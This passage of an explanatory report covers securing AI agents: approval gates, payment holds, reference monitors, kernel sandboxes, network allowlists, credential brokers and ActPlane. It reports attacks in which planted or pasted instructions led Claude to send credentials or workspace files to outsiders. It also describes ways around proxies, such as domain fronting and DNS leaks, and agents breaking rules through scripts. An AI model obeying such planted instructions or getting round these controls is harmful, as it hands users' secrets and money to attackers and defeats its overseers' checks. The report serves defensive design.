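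Yue's gate relied on the agent choosing to ask for approval. The accounts agent's prompt rule, "Get a person's approval for any payment above $10,000", has the same weakness. But with a hold, the payment service stores the agent's request as pending and releases the money only when a person logs in and confirms. The agent's credentials let it create a pending payment but not release one.

If the agent forgets the rule and calls `pay_invoice`, the payment waits for approval. It also waits if a planted sentence persuades the agent that the finance director has already approved it. To get past the hold, the agent would need the approver's login or another route to the bank. A hook in the harness falls between the two designs, because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory but some agents can get round it.

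Stopping an agent raises the same problem. Yue's commands to stop were just more text for the model to read. Stopping an agent reliably requires ending the process or revoking its credentials.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

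Under Article 14, the required oversight depends on the risk, and people don't generally have to approve each action. The article comes closest to requiring this for remote biometric identification, where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An agent that pays suppliers probably belongs to neither group, so the company in the example would be adding a gate voluntarily rather than to comply with Article 14.

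### What people do when an agent asks

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic reported rates of 93% when it introduced auto mode and 97% in August 2026. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may think harder about a plan than about a single command, although plans may also contain more to object to.

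Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative, because all of them saw a command that they should have refused. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why even fresh testers failed to refuse the command about five times in six. Some probably didn't understand it.

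Many people stop answering prompts altogether. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by around 750 sessions. By June, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands in advance. Many of those rules covered any Python or JavaScript program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. Automatic approval also featured in 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files.

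Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate their diligence. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is some support for using approval gates selectively, although the evidence is self-reported.

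Yan tested people from outside the software industry. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of deciding:

| Who decides | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
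|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules that the participant wrote | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The standing rules did worst mainly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why this group was more permissive than the others. But they felt no less in control, so a user's confidence is poor evidence that an approval gate is working.

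These results may exaggerate the problem. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and a user who approves an unplanned lounge pass may have decided to buy one, whereas a clerk who approves a payment to the wrong account has made a mistake. Still, an approval step that lets through 40% of unrequested actions is weak protection on its own.

### Fewer requests, and better ones

Critics of approval gates conclude that repeated requests turn reviewers into what Wang and colleagues call "OK-button machines", which can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can have a worse outcome than one that sends five. He treats attention as limited, so each unnecessary request leaves less for the important one. His results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers, but they fit the decline that Anthropic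 measured.

Supporters reply that companies should ask less often. A sandbox helps because an agent that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need permission for each step. Anthropic's *Beyond Permission Prompts* (Dworken and Weller-Davies, 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Risk-adaptive approval also reduces prompts by letting low-risk actions through and asking only about the rest. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system of this type that stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests while completing only 2% less useful work.

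Yan's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often is not enough to make people approve fewer overreaching actions. The model cut requests from 18 to 10 and still referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but they approved no fewer of them. The session took about 11 minutes, though, so participants may not have had time to tire. Fewer requests could help much more over a working day.

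The second reply is to give approvers better information. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt state whether the user can undo the action and how. This would help approvers spend their time on actions they can't undo. But Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, and people still approved many actions they hadn't asked for. An approver probably also needs something to compare the request with, such as the original instruction or the registered account number.

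A company can also limit the number of approval requests per task. When the agent reaches the limit, the task should stop so that somebody can review the whole job, since a long series of requests often means that the agent is confused or under attack. The remaining actions must not go through automatically, because an attacker could then make the agent use up the limit on trivial requests and carry out harmful actions without approval.

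*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, choosing reviewers who know the subject, and not letting anyone approve an action they would benefit from. Finance departments already follow the last of these when they bar employees from approving their own payment requests.

### A gate for the $10,000 payment

Suppose the accounts agent handles 200 invoices a day, makes five tool calls for each, and finds ten invoices above $10,000. Approving every call would mean 1,000 decisions a day. Approving only the large payments means ten, and at three minutes each they take half an hour. For an invoice of $12,600, the gate could work like this:

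1. The agent calls `pay_invoice`. The payment service stores the payment as pending and tells the agent, which moves on to the next invoice.
2. The service builds the approval screen from the invoice, the supplier register and past payments. The screen puts the requested account beside the registered one and warns that the bank may not be able to recall the money.
3. A person with authority over payments, other than the one who gave the agent its task, approves or refuses.
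4. The service releases exactly that payment, once. If nobody has answered by the end of the next working day, it cancels the request and alerts the accounts manager.

The $8,400 invoice with the invented account number is below the threshold, so this gate doesn't cover it. Lowering the threshold to zero would catch it only if the clerk stayed alert through 200 requests a day. It is better to send the clerk only the payments whose account number fails the code check against the register. The service should also add up all payments against the same invoice, so that splitting a payment doesn't avoid the gate.

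A person should approve any change to a supplier's bank details requested by email, whatever the payment amount. The agent is not allowed to change the supplier register, so it can only propose the new details for a person to enter. That person should ring the supplier on the number the company already had, because a fraudster could have supplied the one in the email.

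## The case for enforcement outside the agent

The payment hold works even if the agent does not follow the approval rule, because the payment service enforces the rule itself. People who favour enforcement outside the agent want every rule that ordinary code can check to be enforced this way. They would rather make a forbidden action impossible than make the model less likely to propose it. Their main arguments come from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal.

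### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little about an authorised user who wrote a program to read someone else's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. This mechanism compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

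- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access. Any program that can skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson showed how a commercial Honeywell system failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check completely and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

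An agent is in much the same position as the Air Force's authorised user. It has legitimate access, and nobody can predict everything it will do with that access. A language model can't be its own reference monitor, because nobody can yet analyse one well enough to know how it will respond to every input. But people can check a few lines of code that compare an account number with a register.

Anderson also doubted that attacking a system could show it was secure, since a better team might succeed where the first had failed. For example, Trajectory Labs failed to break Claude Code's auto mode, but a targeted attack later got through. The same objection applies to a monitor that people have attacked but never analysed.

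How hard it is to confine an untrusted party depends largely on what that party can do. Anderson thought a flawed machine could still run a secure database service if its users could only send queries, not write programs, and if the people who built and maintained the system were trustworthy. By the same reasoning, an accounts agent with four or five tools is much easier to confine than a coding agent with a command line.

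### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), developed this thinking into eight design principles. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, which matches Anderson's second requirement. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. It limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, so it is useful even if nobody sends the accounts agent a malicious email. The agent needs to read the supplier register and request payments, so its credentials should allow only those actions.

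Saltzer and Schroeder also advise listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing.

A program with limited privileges can still misuse the ones it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler could write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

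The operating system did check that request, but it allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to keep the two apart. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The accounts agent could become one too, because the company authorizes it to make payments while a supplier's email can influence whom it pays. A check outside the agent therefore does little good if it verifies only that the agent may make payments.

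One remedy is to give the agent only the permissions of the person making the request. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes a design from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which sales and finance staff use the same agent. When a salesperson asks it for customer contracts, it can retrieve only what the sales department may see.

Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. A similar change to `pay_invoice` would remove its `account` field. The agent would send only an invoice number, and the payment service would look up the supplier's account. The agent could still pick the wrong invoice, but it could not request a payment to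 an invented account.

### What a check can guarantee

The central claim can be stated in a few symbols. Let *p(a)* be the probability that the model proposes action *a* at some step, given everything in its prompt. Let *A* be the set of permitted actions. A sound monitor intercepts every proposal, decides correctly whether it belongs to *A*, and stops it before it takes effect if it doesn't. Then

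P(*a* is carried out) = *p(a)* if *a* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

The zero doesn't depend on *p(a)*, so the monitor will still block a forbidden proposal even if an attacker raises its chance from one in a million to near certainty. A sound monitor would also block every repeated attempt, whereas a filter that misses 5% of malicious calls would let at least one of 20 through 64% of the time, if its errors were independent.

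Within *A*, the model's behaviour still determines which action is taken. If *H* is the set of harmful actions, the chance of harm at one step is the sum of *p(a)* over the actions in both *A* and *H*. A company can reduce that sum by writing tighter rules, which shrinks the overlap between the two sets, or by using a better model, which makes the actions in the overlap less likely.

For example, suppose 2% of the payments an agent proposes are harmful, and three-quarters of those would go to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. Checking the account would cut harmful payments to 0.5% of proposals. The rest might be duplicates or payments for goods that never arrived, and an attacker who controlled the model could make those much more common. In its guidance on connecting agents to cloud resources, AWS therefore advises developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions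 allow.

The claim is close to trivial mathematically. Most of the disagreement is about its assumptions, namely whether real monitors are sound, whether anyone can write down *A*, and whether models might become reliable enough to make the guarantee unnecessary. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system.

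### One check for three causes

If the payment service keeps the `account` field, its check could look like this:

```python
def permitted(payment):
    invoice = invoices[payment.invoice_id]
    return (
        payment.account == register[invoice.supplier]
        and payment.amount == invoice.amount
        and not invoice.paid
        and (payment.amount <= 10_000 or invoice.approved)
    )
```

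The agent must not be able to edit this code or the records the code reads. The service also has to run the check and mark the invoice as paid in a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass.

When the agent invents an account number for the $8,400 invoice, the first comparison fails and no money moves. The comparison is with this supplier's own account, so it also fails if the invented number belongs to another supplier.

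The email about the new bank could mislead the agent in two ways. If the agent tries to change the register, the database rejects the change because the agent's login is read-only. If it tries to pay the new account without changing the register, the payment fails the same comparison as the invented number.

The check also blocks the payment if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, and tries to move company money to an account of its choosing. The function never receives the prompt, the email or the agent's reasons, so it blocks a wrong account number whatever the cause. Improvements to the model address more specific causes. For instance, training against injection doesn't stop an agent from guessing when a number is missing.

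The three causes differ in how severely they test the monitor. An agent that has made up a number isn't trying to get round the check, whereas an attacker or a misaligned model may be. Anderson criticised the commercial systems of his day because their designers had built controls against accidents and assumed that nobody would attack the systems deliberately. A code hook inside the agent's process may be enough to catch invented numbers but still fail against a deliberate attempt to avoid it.

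The check also makes the register more important. If a clerk believes the fraudulent email and enters the new bank details, the payment service will send the fraudster every later payment meant for that supplier, so the phone call to the number on file is still necessary.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Some rules are beyond even a perfect monitor. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violation shows at a definite step, after which nothing can undo it. If *G* is the set of acceptable runs, then for every unacceptable run *s* there is a step *i* such that

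no continuation of the first *i* steps of *s* is in *G*

"Pay only the supplier's registered account" is a safety property, because a run becomes unacceptable at the first wrong payment. The approval rule and the rule against changing production records are also safety properties.

The permitted set can also depend on what has already happened. Schneider gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It permits every action in the first state. Reading a file moves it to the second, where it permits everything except sending. The condition `not invoice.paid` works similarly, since each payment removes an action from *A*.

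The rule "pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because however long the agent delays, it could still pay later, so there is no definite step at which it breaks the rule. Adding a 30-day deadline creates such a step but doesn't help a monitor that can only stop the agent, because stopping the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing with the invoice unpaid. A monitor that could also make payments could do more, but it would then be doing part of the agent's job.

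Rules about information are hard to enforce for a different reason. Suppose the agent must not reveal a supplier's credit rating in its letters. Whether a letter reveals the rating depends partly on what the agent would have written if the rating had been different, but a monitor can observe only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no letters after the agent has opened the credit file, but that also blocks harmless letters.

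Schneider's result doesn't rule out a monitor for the rule against misleading letters, because sending such a letter is a definite step. But his monitors need a test that a computer can evaluate, and nobody has a dependable one for "misleading".

Even a simple rule can be hard to define completely. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. In a March 2026 submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic gave the example of an agent without email access that could pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

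### The NCSC's reasoning

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applies Hardy's idea to language models. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no equivalent repair for a system that mixes instructions and data. He therefore wants developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

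To estimate the impact, he suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the accounts agent, that means asking what a fraudster could do with `pay_invoice`. If the fraudster could pay any account, the company has a serious problem even if its model resists most injections. If the payment service accepts only registered accounts and unpaid invoices, the fraudster could do much less. He therefore wants designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

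He also likes a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier can't pay invoices from the company's account, so an agent that has just read a supplier's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the accounts agent from doing its job, since it has to read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. The company would have to divide the work so that the part with access to payments never reads the emails.

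David C supports some measures at the model level. He recommends marking outside text because it makes attacks harder, but he distrusts filters that look for known phrases, which an attacker can reword endlessly. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. A deterministic check also helps here, because each refusal leaves a record that somebody can investigate.

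### Who else holds this view

AWS takes one of the firmest positions. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its submission to NIST, calls deterministic controls outside the agent "the starting point for agentic security". It describes a "security box" that every interaction between the agent and the outside world must pass through, with fixed limits on tools, operations and data. An AWS executive and a fellow at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, make the same argument about confidential data in a paper covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They would filter out records the user isn't allowed to see before the results reach the model, so that the model can't reveal them.

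AWS still uses classifiers to inspect prompts and responses, and wants people to make the final decision on high-consequence actions. Although it says models are not security enforcement mechanisms, it expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some of the fixed limits. AWS has a commercial interest in recommending its security box because it sells the products that implement it, but the argument for the box doesn't depend on who sells it.

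*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) describes a hybrid of deterministic controls and defences that rely on a model's reasoning. Google Cloud puts the deterministic controls in the first of two layers, where policy engines outside the model monitor and control what the agent does. Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users, also recommends several layers in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). These include defences in the model, sandboxes and, for high-consequence actions, deterministic policy checks.

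Anthropic's submission to NIST likewise recommends sandboxes and least privilege alongside more robust models. It also recommends matching the controls to what the agent can reach, so a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs fewer controls than an agent that can change production systems.

Standards bodies have been more cautious. NIST asked for advice on securing agents in January 2026, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a deterministic enforcement layer among the most frequent requests in the responses. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. In the summary, NIST is reporting respondents' views, not endorsing a particular design.

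## Confining an agent with the operating system, the network and credentials

The payment service can check every payment because every payment has to pass through it. No single service controls access to files, network connections and passwords, and an agent that runs its own code can reach them in many ways. Suppose the company lets the accounts agent write and run short Python scripts, because some suppliers send invoices in formats its tools can't read. The agent can now act without calling `pay_invoice` or any other tool on its list, so the company needs limits that also apply to the scripts.

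### Why a check on tool calls misses what a script does

A hook in the harness checks only the request to run a script, such as `python3 read_invoice.py`. The script then runs as a separate process and can read the supplier register and upload it to a server abroad without making another tool call, so the harness's log would show one routine command.

Inspecting a script before it runs helps only a little, because the script can download more code or start other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's AI Red Team published in January 2026, notes that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. The team therefore recommends operating system limits, which cover every process in the sandbox regardless of how it started.

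### File and process limits in the kernel

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Any program that a script starts has to do the same, so a limit in the kernel applies to all of them. Linux has several mechanisms for setting such limits, and a sandbox usually combines them:

- **Namespaces** give a process its own view of the file system, the other running processes and the network. If a folder is missing from that view, the process has no path by which to open it.
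- **Seccomp** filters system calls by their number and arguments. It can block a whole type of call, but it can't tell which file a program wants to open, because the call contains only a pointer to the file's name and a filter can't follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* therefore warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It is a tool for reducing how much of the kernel a program can reach.
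- **Linux Security Module hooks** are points in the kernel's code where a security module can refuse an operation, such as opening a file or starting a program. By then the kernel has worked out which file the program means, so the module can apply rules about particular files.
- **Landlock** is one of these security modules. As Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains, it lets any process restrict its own access to files and the network, even without administrator rights.

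On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job. The harness starts a command under a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel enforces the profile.

Codex shows how the parts fit together. On Linux, its sandbox uses seccomp and bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces:

1. The harness works out from its settings which folders a command may write to and whether it may use the network.
2. Bubblewrap creates a view of the machine in which only those folders are writable.
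3. The sandbox adds the seccomp filter and starts the command. Every process that the command starts inherits both sets of limits.
4. If a script tries to write elsewhere, the kernel refuses and the script gets an error.

The rules a sandbox enforces matter more than the mechanism it uses. Codex limited file access with Landlock rather than bubblewrap when Willison (2025) examined it in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, but the result was much the same. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands by default have no network access and can write only to the workspace, the folder the agent is working in. Even inside the workspace, Codex's own settings and the version-control records are read-only.

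Claude Code has a similar limit on writing but a looser one on reading. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that commonly hold cloud passwords and login keys. The user has to block access to those files separately. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, so a company that depends on the sandbox has to change that setting too.

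### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with its own file system and uses namespaces to separate it from the rest of the machine. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a hardened container in which the agent runs as an ordinary user with no administrator privileges, has read-only access to its code folder, and has no external network. Limits of 2 GB of memory and 100 processes stop a runaway script from exhausting the machine.

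All the containers on a machine still use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape. The Linux kernel is also far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the monitor completely. Two alternatives reduce the agent's contact with it:

| | What the agent's code shares with the host | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Low |
| gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself | A small part of the kernel, reached through gVisor | Almost none for pure calculation; simple system calls take about twice as long; heavy opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
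| MicroVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Higher than a container, though Firecracker, one such system, can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds |

Anthropic points out that a virtual machine isn't always the safest choice, because its security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices. A virtual machine also doesn't protect any folder that the company shares with it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and lets the user share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. For the accounts agent, the company could share the incoming invoices as read-only and give the scripts a separate output folder.

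Stronger isolation also makes the agent harder to watch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate security teams couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine with their usual monitoring software. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Outbound network rules

Some agents need no network at all. For others, the company can use an allowlist, a list of the destinations the agent may contact. The usual design puts a proxy outside the sandbox and makes it the only way out:

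1. A script asks the proxy to connect it to a named host.
2. The proxy looks for the name on the allowlist.
3. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection and passes the traffic along. Otherwise it refuses and can log the attempt.

A script that tries to connect without the proxy fails, because the sandbox has no other route to the network. File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the login keys it reads, while one with unrestricted file access could alter system files to gain network access.

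An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why network rules matter even with a well-trained model. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The rate is weak evidence about other attacks because it comes from one prompt, but the reason the attack worked applies more widely. Anthropic's defences in the model compare an action with what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. A rule blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer regardless of who gave the instruction.

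Many proxies check only the host name that the program supplies, because encryption hides the rest. A program can exploit this through domain fronting, where it gives the proxy the name of an allowed site and then, inside the encrypted connection, asks for a different site on the same hosting service. The proxy can prevent this by decrypting and inspecting the traffic, which requires installing its certificate in the sandbox. Looking up a host's address can also leak data, since a program can put stolen text in the name it looks up. NVIDIA therefore recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers.

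An allowlist also permits everything a program can do at an allowed host. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher put a file in Cowork's workspace with hidden instructions and an API key for an account that an attacker would control. Claude used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account, and the proxy let them through because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a grant of capability, because an attacker can use every function available at an allowed host. The company fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

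### Keeping passwords and keys away from the agent

A script can't leak a password that it never receives. A credential broker, a proxy that holds the secrets and adds them to outgoing requests, lets an agent use a service without seeing its key. Deno's *Security* describes how the company's sandbox service does this:

1. The developer gives Deno the real key and names the hosts that may receive it.
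2. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key contains a placeholder.
3. The agent's code puts the placeholder in its request, as if it were the key.
4. Outside the sandbox, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, but only if the request is going to one of the named hosts.

If the agent's environment variable holds a placeholder instead of the real key, a planted instruction that makes the agent email the variable to an attacker gives away only a useless string. Docker's *sbx secret set-custom* describes an experimental feature that works this way. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that storing the key in a secrets manager isn't enough if the software then loads it into the agent's environment, where the agent's code can read it. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts. This protects the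 secrets, but an agent that needs them during its work can't use them.

A broker protects the key but not the service the key opens. If the accounts agent's sandbox can reach the payment service through a broker, any script in the sandbox can send a payment request and the broker will attach the key, bypassing a hook on `pay_invoice` that asks for approval above $10,000. It would be safer to leave the payment service off the sandbox's allowlist and keep the key in the tool server that carries out `pay_invoice`. Scripts would then have no route to the payment service, so the agent would have to use the tool.

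### Permissions on the resource itself

The database can enforce its own limits, whatever program connects to it. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, an administrator could create the accounts agent's login like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE accounts_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON suppliers, invoices TO accounts_agent;
```

If the only permission an agent's PostgreSQL role has is `SELECT` (read) on the supplier register, the database will reject its attempts to change a supplier's bank details, whether they come from a tool or a script. The role also can't read other tables, such as payroll. This restriction doesn't stop the agent from copying the register into a letter, because the agent needs to read the register for its work.

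When the agent needs to change something, the company can limit how long its permission lasts. A short-lived token stops working after a set time, so a thief who finds an old one in a log can't use it. Cowork gives each session a token with fewer rights than the user's own, and an administrator can cancel it without locking the user out. But short lifetimes give little protection against misuse during the session, because a fraudulent payment takes only seconds.

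Protected backups help a company recover records that an agent deletes or corrupts because its permissions were too loose. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the backups, so the company should keep them under a separate account, ideally in storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. Staff also need to practise restoring the data, or they may not discover that a backup is faulty until they need it. Restoring yesterday's register would remove a false bank account, but it wouldn't recover money already sent there.

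### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, chose its controls for coding agents that run with a developer's permissions. It treats three as mandatory and recommends six more:

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Malicious code could send data out or give an attacker remote control |
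| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | Some files there run automatically, so changing one can start code outside the sandbox |
| Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Hooks and tool-server start-up commands in these files often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | The agent could explore the machine and find secrets |
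| Sandbox the whole development environment, including hooks and tool servers | Recommended | Any part left outside could run harmful code with the user's permissions |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel could let code escape |
| Require approval for each exception to the isolation rules | Recommended | One approval could otherwise cover many later actions |
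| Insert secrets from outside instead of sharing them with the agent | Recommended | The agent's code can't reveal a secret it doesn't have |
| Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Code and secrets build up in old ones |

NVIDIA's strictest rule covers configuration files. A user may approve some writes outside the workspace, but should not be able to approve writes to configuration files, which a person should have to edit by hand. An attacker who adds a malicious hook to a shared code repository could affect everyone who copies the repository.

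The list is based on the team's experience, and the guidance gives no measurements of how much each control helps. The guidance also excludes inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility, so it would not cover an invented account number.

### Checking a script's actions with ActPlane

A sandbox can forbid writing to a folder, but many rules depend on what happened earlier. "Run the tests before committing" allows a commit (saving a version of the code) only after the tests pass. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 29% concerned a single event that the kernel can observe, such as deleting a file. Another 16% concerned a sequence of events or the movement of data. Most of the rest concerned the contents of files or matters such as how the agent should explain itself.

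Their system, ActPlane, enforces the first two kinds in the Linux kernel. It works as follows:

1. An agent reads the project and translates an instruction into a short rule. The agent is useful here because instructions often leave out details, such as which command runs the tests. One rule reads `kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0`, which ends any attempt to commit unless the tests have run and passed.
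2. A compiler turns the rules into compact tables and loads them into a program inside the kernel. ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs there.
3. The program attaches to kernel events such as starting a process, opening or deleting a file, and connecting to the network.
4. It puts labels on processes, files and network endpoints to record what has influenced them. If a process reads a file of passwords, it gets that file's label, and so does anything it then writes to.
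5. At each event, the program compares the labels and the history with the rules. It can block the operation before it happens, kill the process just afterwards, or only send a notice.
6. The harness tells the agent which rule applied and what to do instead.

If the agent runs a script that contains the forbidden `git commit`, the kernel still has to start Git. The new process inherits the agent's label from the script, so ActPlane can match it to the rule. The agent can add stricter rules for itself while it works, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

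Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 simulated runs of a coding agent. In 114 of the runs the agent broke a rule, either directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. A run counted as correct if the agent returned to compliance after breaking a rule, or if it had followed the rules and the control didn't wrongly interfere:

| Control | Correct runs | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs handled wrongly (of 76) |
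|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Code searches tool calls for forbidden patterns | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane with a generic error message | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with an explanation | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The three controls on tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of violations, and almost none of those hidden in a harmless-looking file. ActPlane detected 77.2%. When it returned a generic error instead of explaining the refusal, it still detected 75.4%, but the agent then complied in fewer than a third of those cases. Most of the gain in detection therefore comes from checking in the kernel, while most of the gain in corrected behaviour comes from explaining the refusal. The detection rate is more useful to a company worried about attackers, since an attacker won't try to comply.

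ActPlane missed nearly a quarter of violations, partly because the translating agent wrote rules that were too narrow. After the agent saw the missed cases and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%, but this test reused the same runs, so the rate might be lower for new violations.

In a second test, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106 of 361 workplace tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, using rules that a model had written from the task descriptions alone. The 28 it did not stop included harmful chat messages and changes made inside a separate service, such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

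These results come from ActPlane's developers, who designed the first test around the indirect actions their system is meant to catch. Models also wrote the runs and judged the outcomes, although people checked a sample. The slowdown measurements are easier to trust because they don't require anyone to judge outcomes. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel, a much heavier job, by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. These tests triggered no rules, so they don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

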